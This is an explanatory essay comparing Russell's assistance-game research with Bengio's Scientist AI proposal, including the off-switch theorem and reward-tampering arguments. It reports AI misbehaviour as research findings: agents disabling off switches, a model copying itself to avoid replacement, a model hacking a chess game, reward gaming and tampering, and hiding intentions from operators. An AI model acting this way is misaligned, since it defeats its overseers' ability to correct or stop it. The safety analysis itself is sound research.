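# Uncertainty about human objectives and uncertainty about theories of the world in safe AI design

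## Two things an AI can be uncertain about

An AI system can be wrong about what people want from it or about how the world is. Two research programmes in AI safety each concentrate on one of these errors, and both try to limit the damage by building systems that represent their own uncertainty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators study machines that must serve people while uncertain about what those people want. They model this situation mathematically as an assistance game. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, and his collaborators propose a Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that explains data and estimates the probability of statements about the world.

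In both programmes, a system is "uncertain" about something when it assigns probabilities to several possibilities and computes with all of them instead of settling on one. The term doesn't imply a feeling of doubt. The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning to act, and Bayesian statistics, which is concerned with learning from evidence.

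### Agents, rewards and policies

Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which covers people, robots, corporations and thermostats. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for entities that act to achieve goals. In that paper, a system can have more or less agency, depending on its range of possible actions, its intelligence and its goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is not, provided its makers train it only to report accurate probabilities. If they artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs, it would have a preference.

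Engineers usually write a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the textbook formulation, in which the agent must choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The expected sum is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent learns by trying actions, recording the rewards that follow, and adjusting its policy.

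*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. The designers of a vacuum robot reward it for each act of cleaning up dirt, which sounds reasonable. The policy that earns the most reward is to clean up some dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again until the battery runs out. This policy is the best one for the reward function the robot received, but that function was not the one the designers had in mind.

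### Learning from evidence

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account, and Bayesian updating is the calculation that turns the prior into the posterior.

Suppose it rains on 20 nights out of 100, and somebody wakes up to find the lawn wet. After a rainy night the lawn is wet 90% of the time. After a dry night it is wet 10% of the time, because a sprinkler sometimes runs. Of the 100 nights, the 20 rainy ones produce 18 wet lawns and the 80 dry ones produce 8. That makes 26 wet lawns, of which 18 come from rain, so the posterior probability of rain is 18/26, or about 69%. In symbols:

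P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 20% to 69%. In a rainier place, with a prior of 50%, the same lawn would raise it to 90%, because the posterior depends on the prior as well as the evidence. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the street, which the sprinkler cannot reach, is dry, the probability of rain falls again.

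The rain in this example is a latent variable, something that people never observe directly and have to infer from what they do observe. Human wishes and the truth of a scientific theory are also latent variables, which is why both programmes can use the same arithmetic. In Russell's programme, the hypotheses are candidate reward functions, each a guess at what a person wants, and the evidence is human behaviour, including choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. In Bengio's programme, the hypotheses are explanations of how the world works, and the evidence is data, including records of what people have said and written. Bengio's programme also gives shorter theories a higher prior probability, which falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory.

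An agent has objective uncertainty when its goal is to satisfy the people it serves but it is unsure what they want. Theory uncertainty is uncertainty about which explanation of the world is true, expressed as probabilities over competing theories. Computers cannot update either kind of uncertainty exactly on problems of realistic size. Bengio and colleagues point out that even for the wet lawn, an exact answer would require summing over every alternative cause, such as sleet or sprinklers, so they propose training a neural network to approximate the result.

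### What certainty does to a mistake

Both programmes start from the worry that an agent assigning probability 1 to a mistaken objective, or to a mistaken belief about the world, will use all of its ability to act on the mistake, because nothing in its calculation counts against doing so. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable.

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell uses the term "standard model" for the practice in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He accepts that this suits a game of Go, where the rules define winning. For real-world tasks, he thinks people are very unlikely to state the objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine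 may act pre-emptively so that nobody can prevent it from achieving the objective as stated. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives a small version of this result. An agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its own off switch, unless the person in charge of the switch is perfectly rational. Being off means losing the reward, and an agent that is certain of its objective can only interpret a press of the switch as a possible human error.

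Certainty about facts can do comparable harm. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the standard ways of training neural networks give a learner no reason to spread its belief among them. If only one of two such explanations implies that an action is dangerous, a learner that has settled on the other will confidently predict that the action is safe. Planning can amplify the error. A program that searches for the best action inside a learned model of the world tends to find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", outcomes that look excellent in the model but do not exist in reality. This happens because the search favors unusually good outcomes, and the model's errors can produce them.

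These arguments concern idealised agents that exactly maximise the objectives they have, and real systems do so only roughly. Russell goes further than the idealisation strictly allows when he calls loss of control "almost inevitable" under the standard model. The direction of the argument still seems right to me, because a system that cannot represent the possibility that it is wrong has no reason to check for mistakes.

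### An archive that may or may not matter

The example used throughout is an AI assistant that looks after a small firm's file storage. The disk is nearly full, and the owner tells the assistant to free some space. The largest item is an archive of old project files that nobody has opened for years. Deleting it would finish the job in one step, but it would be permanent.

The assistant may be unsure whether the owner wants to keep the archive, which is uncertainty about an objective. People keep many things they never open, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes for reasons they would struggle to explain. The instruction to free some space doesn't settle the question, because the owner may not have been thinking of the archive.

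The assistant may also be uncertain about a fact, such as whether another copy of the files exists. An old log has an entry for a backup to a second machine, which the assistant cannot reach. The backup may have succeeded and the files may still be there, or somebody may have wiped the machine last spring.

The owner suffers a serious loss only if the archive matters and no other copy exists. An assistant will delete the archive if it is wrongly certain that the owner does not care about it, or if it is wrongly certain that a backup exists, even if it knows how much the files matter. Hearing the owner say "I need those" could correct the first error, and searching the disks for another copy could correct the second, but neither would correct the other error.

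### Where the two programmes came from

AI researchers took up uncertainty about facts long before uncertainty about objectives. In the 1980s, as Russell recounts, probability theory became the field's main tool for handling unreliable observations and unpredictable effects, largely thanks to Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Researchers still assumed that the objective was known. This assumption had a technical justification, because an agent that can never learn more about its reward function can act on the average of the possible reward functions without changing its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this justification fails when the agent can get evidence about the objective while it works, for instance when a person reaches for the off switch.

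The Berkeley programme took shape in 2016. In June, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published its first formal paper, on what they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later renamed "assistance games". The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August under Russell's leadership, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, and the off-switch paper followed in November. Russell presented the argument to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates the book's central claim that a machine should be uncertain about our objectives and still obliged to pursue them on our behalf.

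Bengio came to the subject later, from a career in neural networks. He dates his change of direction to 2023, when he concluded that private laboratories were moving quickly towards human-level AI without knowing how to make it safe. He and his co-authors published the Scientist AI proposal in February 2025, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio explains the urgency with examples of what existing models had done. In one experiment, a model that learned it would be replaced copied its code into the system where its successor would run. Another model, facing defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win. Such tests show that models can behave in these ways, but give little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use. The most recent full statement of the theory is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,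 by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). The two groups are connected through Michael Cohen of Berkeley, an author of both Scientist AI papers.

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than either programme. *Thinking inside the box*, an early study of such "oracles", found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explained that most oracles would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the answers. Much of that work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

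The two programmes therefore differ in more than what the agent is uncertain about. In an assistance game, the agent's goal is always to do well by the human, but it has to learn from evidence what that involves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to pursue coffee for itself. In the archive example, the instruction to free some space is evidence of what the owner wants, and the agent's goal remains to satisfy the owner, whatever the evidence shows.

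Russell's programme gives an AI a goal but leaves it uncertain about the goal's content. In Bengio's Scientist AI, the central component, called the Predictor, has no goal and is uncertain only about facts. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its training never rewards it for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. It can estimate the probability that the owner wants the archive kept, just as it can estimate the probability that a second copy exists, and it has no incentive to make either statement true. Separate code, with explicit criteria that people can inspect, decides whether the complete system acts or withholds an answer.

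## The case for keeping an AI uncertain about what people want

Russell's programme is based on three design principles and a mathematical model, the assistance game, in which an agent that follows those principles has a reason to let people correct it.

### Russell's three principles

Russell states the principles as follows, here slightly paraphrased:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
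2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle leaves the machine without interests of its own. Much of the economic research on the similar relationship between employer and employee concerns contracts that give the employee a reason to do what the employer wants. In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI whose only goal is to do well by the person differs from an employee. It can fail the person through ignorance of what they want, but it has no competing desires for a contract to counteract. The principles leave open whether any training process would reliably produce a machine with only that objective.

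The second principle makes the machine uncertain about what people want, and the third explains how it can reduce that uncertainty. Treating behaviour as evidence is different from copying it. If an owner deletes the wrong folder, a machine that imitates people would learn to delete folders, whereas a machine that reasons about why people act as they do has to allow for mistakes.

In slides from a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell referred to human "values", but he later wrote "preferences". The later word is probably safer, since "values" can suggest that somebody must first settle which moral code to install. He calls the resulting systems "provably beneficial". In slides hosted by TU Wien, a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives rather than its own. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports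 that in a talk at Oxford in February 2025, Russell described provably beneficial AI as AI whose actions people can bound and control using mathematical guarantees. A year later he was warning about the race between companies, and Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reported this as a warning of possible human extinction.

The word "provably" needs some care, because a proof about an assistance game applies to a real assistant only to the extent that the real user resembles the human in the game.

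### The assistance game

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards. It starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning adds a second player who is trying to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by these components:

- a set S of states of the world, such as the possible contents of the firm's disks;
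- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- a transition rule, T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the human takes action a_H and the AI takes action a_R in state s;
- a set Θ of goal parameters, where each θ is one complete description of what the human might want;
- a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor.

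The game starts with a randomly chosen state and goal θ. The human observes θ, but the AI does not. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The AI cannot observe this reward, and its policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

Suppose the assistant has established that no second copy of the archive exists, so only the owner's wishes are in doubt. θ has two possible values: either the owner has no use for the archive, and deleting it is worth +10 for the space it frees, or the owner needs it, and deleting it is worth −30. The assistant initially assigns probability 0.8 to the first case and 0.2 to the second.

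The AI's belief b(θ) is its current probability for each goal. When the human acts, the AI updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) = b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b(θ′) × P(a_H | s, θ′)

The human model, P(a_H | s, θ), is the AI's assumption about how likely a person with goal θ is to take the observed action a_H in state s. Everything the AI learns about the person depends on this model.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, because θ is the only thing the human knows and the AI doesn't, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ. The assistant can therefore discard the conversation history once it has used it to update its belief. The proof concerns the best two players could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand, which a person and a newly installed assistant have not done.

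*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player holds private information and sends a signal to another. Here the sender's private information includes their tastes and how far their choices stray from them. The assistance game differs from other signalling games in that the receiver tries to maximise the sender's payoff.

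A human has a reason to teach a robot what they want, even if the reward doesn't mention teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to the person and each paperclip 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that started out treating every ratio of values as equally likely would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains about 4 overall. A robot that assumes people are always trying to do the job efficiently will misread someone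 who is trying to teach it.

### How choices become evidence

If people always chose the best action for their goals, one careless click could rule out the truth for good. Most work in this area therefore assumes that people choose better actions more often but make mistakes. The usual formula, known as the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, is:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ))

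Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s if their goal is θ. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. The model makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. (The off-switch paper divides by β where this formula multiplies, so there a large β means a less reliable person.)

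Suppose the assistant announces that it will delete the archive, and the owner can allow it or stop it. Allowing the deletion is worth U, which is +10 or −30 depending on θ, and stopping it is worth 0. The formula reduces to:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

With β = 0.1, an owner who has no use for the archive stops the deletion 27% of the time, perhaps out of general caution. An owner who needs the archive stops it 95% of the time. If the owner stops it, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the archive matters from 20% to about 47%. Deletion is then worth roughly −9 on average, so the assistant has good reason to leave the files alone. If the owner allows it, the probability that the archive matters falls below 2%.

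### When uncertainty about the reward changes behaviour

Suppose instead that the owner is unreachable and the assistant will never learn anything more about the archive. Deletion is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so the assistant would delete, just as it would if it were certain that deletion was worth exactly 2. This averaging argument is why AI researchers could ignore uncertainty about objectives for so long.

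An owner who can intervene doesn't automatically change this. Suppose the owner allows 80% of proposed deletions and blocks the rest, without looking at any of them. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 the assistant gets by deleting. In general, if the person's answer doesn't depend on what the action is worth to them, asking never beats the better of acting and doing nothing. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot being struck by lightning, which would turn it off but carry no information about whether it was doing the right thing.

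An off switch becomes useful to the robot if the person presses it more often when the robot's plan is bad. The press is then evidence about the reward, so the averaging argument no longer applies.

### The off-switch theorem

A machine with a fixed goal can have an incentive to disable its off switch. The off-switch game tests whether uncertainty about the goal removes that incentive. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U], the average value of U under its belief. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the switch.

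Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Proposing then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so on average it is worth E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0). The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the amount by which proposing beats the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) − max{E[U], 0}

E[U] is the average gain from the good cases minus the average loss from the bad ones:

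E[U] = E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) − E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

Subtracting E[U] from the value of proposing leaves the average loss. Subtracting 0 leaves the average gain. Since the robot compares proposing with whichever alternative is better, Δ is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Neither term can be negative, so a robot facing a rational human never does worse by leaving the off switch alone. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative value.

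In the archive example the options come out as follows.

| What the assistant does | Owner has no use for the archive (0.8) | Owner needs the archive (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose deletion and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deletion has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30, so its average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking first avoids the bad cases and keeps the good ones, which raises the average to 8. The advantage of asking, Δ, is therefore 6, so the assistant asks even though it thinks deletion is probably fine.

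Real owners make mistakes. With the noisy owner from before (β = 0.1), asking is worth about 5.6 and the incentive to ask drops to 3.6. It reaches zero when the owner would allow a harmful deletion about 39% of the time and block a harmless one about 46% of the time. With an even less reliable owner, the assistant does better by deleting without asking. The incentive depends on how reliable the assistant believes the owner to be, so a wrong model of the owner can remove it even when the owner is perfectly sensible.

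The size of the incentive also depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the curve is centred on 0, the incentive to defer to a rational human is about 4. If it is centred on 20, the robot is fairly confident that the action is good, and the incentive is only about 0.08. The game ignores the value of the human's time, and a penalty of more than about 0.08 for using that time would outweigh the incentive. The theorem guarantees that the incentive is positive but not that it is large, and it can shrink as the robot learns more and becomes less uncertain.

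Two other results support the same programme. Russell reports that, under certain assumptions about the AI's starting beliefs, a robot that solves an assistance game never leaves people worse off on average than they would be without it. He also cites work by Rohin Shah and others in which robots tend to leave a feature of the world unchanged because they do not know its value. Even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will act to give the person more options. For the archive, this favours compressing the files or moving them to a cheaper disk, because the owner can undo either step.

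### From small puzzles to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. The AI has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as over states of the world, and the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. The first method for computing optimal play also had to choose among plans that specified what a human with each possible goal would do, and the number of these plans grew exponentially with the number of goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Even so, studies in this period typically involved about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where the human might want lemons or gemstones.

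*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell, studies a much larger problem, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and the team kept some of them back for testing.

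The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. PPO easily learned to build a known house. When the blueprint was hidden, the standard PPO assistant contributed nothing, because most guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do very little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped somewhat, but the researchers warn in a footnote that this is potentially dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building. The best PPO assistant placed about 7% of the house.

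AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing the consequences of each move, but an assistant in a building game doesn't know what the person will do next or whether a given block belongs in the house. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. For each position on the grid, it gives a probability for every type of block, which is a belief about θ in the formal game. It also gives probabilities for the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to estimate where each move will lead. During training, the block predictions are checked against the true blueprint. With the same simulated builder as in the PPO test, the assistant built 27% of the house. The builder's actions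 fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house finished rose from 71% to 80%.

Training at this scale requires a simulated person, and the choice of simulation mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Two models, one of them an approximate Boltzmann model, followed the theory by choosing optimal or near-optimal actions. Both predicted real people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but fell behind real people because small errors accumulated. The most useful model combined imitation with some planning and finished 44% of the house in five minutes, close to human speed. Assistants trained with the near-optimal models performed worst, which is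 a problem for theoretical work that assumes the Boltzmann formula.

The team then compared the assistance-game approach with two imitations of how companies train AI assistants today. One predicts the builder's next actions and carries them out when it is confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other fine-tunes that predictor on recordings of an expert human helper. With the combined human model as the builder, the results over test houses were:

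| Assistant | House finished | Builder's own actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The saving in the builder's effort is large. The gain in the share finished is within the margin of error.

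Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which helper they had. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants particularly liked how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. It learned to treat a broken block as a correction without specific training, because a person removing a block is evidence about the blueprint.

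The experiment shows that an AI can keep a useful belief over an enormous set of goals and act well on it. It doesn't test the harder part of Russell's second principle, because the participants worked from a blueprint the experimenters gave them. Their goal was therefore exact, and the reward could be computed block by block. An owner who can't say why an old archive matters has no such blueprint. The sample was also small, with sixteen participants doing a single task.

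### Rewarding the goal instead of the approval

Developers train most of today's AI assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the assistant to score well with that model. This rewards answers people approve of, and people can approve of a bad answer if its faults are hard to see.

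In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the true θ, whatever the person believes about the result. Suppose an assistant deletes the archive and reports that it has freed plenty of space. A rater who sees only the report will probably be pleased. In the assistance game, the assistant loses 30 points if the owner needed the files, even if the owner doesn't discover the loss until an audit two years later, so it gains nothing by hiding the loss. Laidlaw and colleagues claim two further advantages. RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions because a question looks less helpful than an answer. An assistance game scores the whole interaction, so a question that prevents a mistake is worth asking. They also claim that the game gives the assistant a reason to remain uncertain while the evidence is ambiguous, and that RLHF has no comparable mechanism.

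The experiment doesn't test these arguments about incentives. The team ran no full RLHF baseline in Minecraft, since RLHF normally involves a single agent, and judging one action is close to meaningless when more than half of an assistant's actions are steps in some direction. They instead compared their assistant with the fine-tuning stage that usually comes before RLHF, and noted that in language models this stage alone often performs nearly as well as the full method.

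Laidlaw and colleagues' plan for language models would shift the difficulty to judging whether the assistant had completed its task. Developers would write a large collection of task descriptions to serve as goals. One language model would play the user, and another would read the task description and judge the assistant's work, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly with the judge. For programming tasks, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. The true reward would then be whatever the judge or the tests could detect. This is a real improvement, because a judge who can see the task description is harder to deceive than someone who sees only the answer. But the judge can also be wrong, and its mistakes would affect the reward the assistant is trained on.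 Laidlaw and colleagues are suitably careful to claim only that their plan would reduce the incentive for deception.

### Guarantees from 2026

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close its play comes to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., July 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game repeated for T rounds. In each round the human observes a preference, which can differ from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

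The players face two problems. The first is the number of possible pairs of policies, which is already 10^20 with ten preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions. The second is that the human and the assistant must settle on compatible policies without starting from a common language. For the first problem, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu. Each human action is a button, the policy fixes what the assistant does when the human presses it, and the human presses whichever button suits their current preference. Adding a useful button helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and good approximation methods exist for problems that have it. For the second problem, the human's algorithm changes its plan only rarely while the assistant's adapts quickly, so the assistant has time to learn what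 each button means before the meanings shift.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure assistance regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms are guaranteed to earn close to a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of that best reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall against this 63% target grows in proportion to T^(3/4), or to √T if the players agree on a code in advance, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall per round is about 0.1 without a code or 0.01 with one, ignoring the same factors. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless two classes of computing problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

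Several conditions limit how far the guarantee applies to a real assistant. It requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which people don't do. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so in the archive example it would learn at once that the deletion had been a mistake. Changes in the human's preferences are fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence them, although such influence is one of the main worries about real assistants. An early mistake also has no effect on later rounds, whereas in a long project it could affect everything after it. Finally, 63% of the best average reward is a modest guarantee for someone worried about rare catastrophes, since an average can be high even when a few rounds go very badly.

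The other method from that month, presented in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), identifies games in which a single human action can reveal the goal completely. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives B a probability of 0.8.

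A robot that interprets people literally assumes that they act as if working alone. Someone who wants A will always place a block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to place one at the side or on top. If the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises from one fifth to only one third, so it puts the next block on top and completes B. If the person starts with a block on top, the robot adds one at the side and also completes B, so a person who wants A can't get it with either first move. Making the robot assume that people are more rational doesn't help, because the side block is consistent with both goals.

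Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons one step further. It assumes the person knows how a literal robot would interpret each move and chooses accordingly. Someone who wants B does best to start on top, because a literal robot could not mistake that move for a step toward A. A block at the side is therefore evidence for A, and the robot's probability for A approaches 1 as the person's assumed rationality increases. The robot places its block at the side and completes A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure gives optimal play in every game where each goal has its own signalling action and sending the signal does not lower the person's payoff. It takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

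They tested the method by calculation, with no human participants, and its benefit depends on whether people signal. If people who want B still start at the side half the time, the robot will build the wrong shape whenever they do. With the starting probabilities above, it would succeed for the 20% who want A and half of the 80% who want B, or 60% overall, compared with 80% for the literal robot. If people do signal, it succeeds every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by arguing that a robot of their type responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block example, anyone who learns what each first move means can get either shape, whereas the literal robot will never build A for anyone.

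## The case for an AI that has no objective and is uncertain only about the world

Bengio's group wants to remove the goal that an assistance game gives the AI. They start from the claim that an AI would need three properties at once to take control away from people.

### Three pillars of agency

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions a system can take and the changes those actions can make. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has almost none, however intelligent they are. A chess program is goal-directed, unlike a photo sorter. Intelligence covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that only a system with all three could escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one should prevent most of those scenarios.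 A system that cannot act has no way to pursue its goals, and many affordances give a system without goals no reason to act in any particular direction.

Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent, but with limits on its goals and its ability to act. It outputs only probabilities, and each question has exactly one correct probability for a given prior and set of data, so a well-trained system has little room to choose its answer for any reason other than accuracy. The training method is also meant to stop goals from forming. The designers think limiting either goals or the ability to act would be enough, but they limit both because agency is a matter of degree and either restriction might fail.

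*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the intended AI to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree. A good enough simulator of those laws would predict what people do, including their plans and lies, without preferring any outcome.

Limiting an AI's affordances restricts it less than it seems to, because people act on the answers they get. Bengio and colleagues accept that even an AI on an isolated computer has some affordances through its human operators. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the AI having no goals, and the definitions alone don't settle much about that. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, like one that sorts photographs, but if somebody always plays the move with the highest rating, the program and the person together play to win.

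How the ratings came about matters more. If developers adjusted the program whenever its own choices won or lost a game, they selected its ratings for their effects. If they trained it to predict how a fixed collection of old games ended, its influence on events played no part in the training. Many training methods lie between these two. A system that developers rewarded for years according to a company's share price would almost certainly end up pursuing outcomes. A system that they scored on each answer separately, against a fixed record, would be much less likely to. Bengio's proposal is best understood as an attempt to get as close as possible to training against a fixed record.

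### Why rewards are a risk

Developers train most advanced systems partly with rewards, and a badly chosen reward leads to trouble, as with the vacuum robot. Bengio and colleagues argue that a well-chosen reward can too. In one experiment, an agent in a video game received a reward only when it collected a coin, which usually lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

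Reward tampering is a more dangerous version of the same failure. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a bear cub whose trainer rewards tricks with fish. The method works until the cub is a grown grizzly and can take the fish itself. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. Because that number went up every time the agent did what people asked, its training fits two explanations equally well. The reward could come from satisfying requests or from a certain memory location holding a high value. An agent that understands its training and can write to that memory gets far more reward by acting on the second explanation, because it can give itself the maximum at every step, including those when it would have failed to satisfy anyone.

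Operators would object if they noticed an agent tampering with its reward. An agent that counts all future rewards would therefore also need to stay switched on, keep control of its hardware and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the policy with the highest expected long-term reward.

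That result describes the best possible policy for a reward, which training doesn't necessarily produce. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, and an agent under close supervision never earned any by tampering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would need a deep understanding of computing and machine learning to see that an untried action would earn reward, but they reply that AI companies are working to give their systems this understanding. They also cite an experiment in which existing models tampered with their rewards in weak ways, in situations the experimenters engineered. The argument is a good reason for concern about very capable agents, but it doesn't establish how capable an agent would have to be to tamper with its reward.

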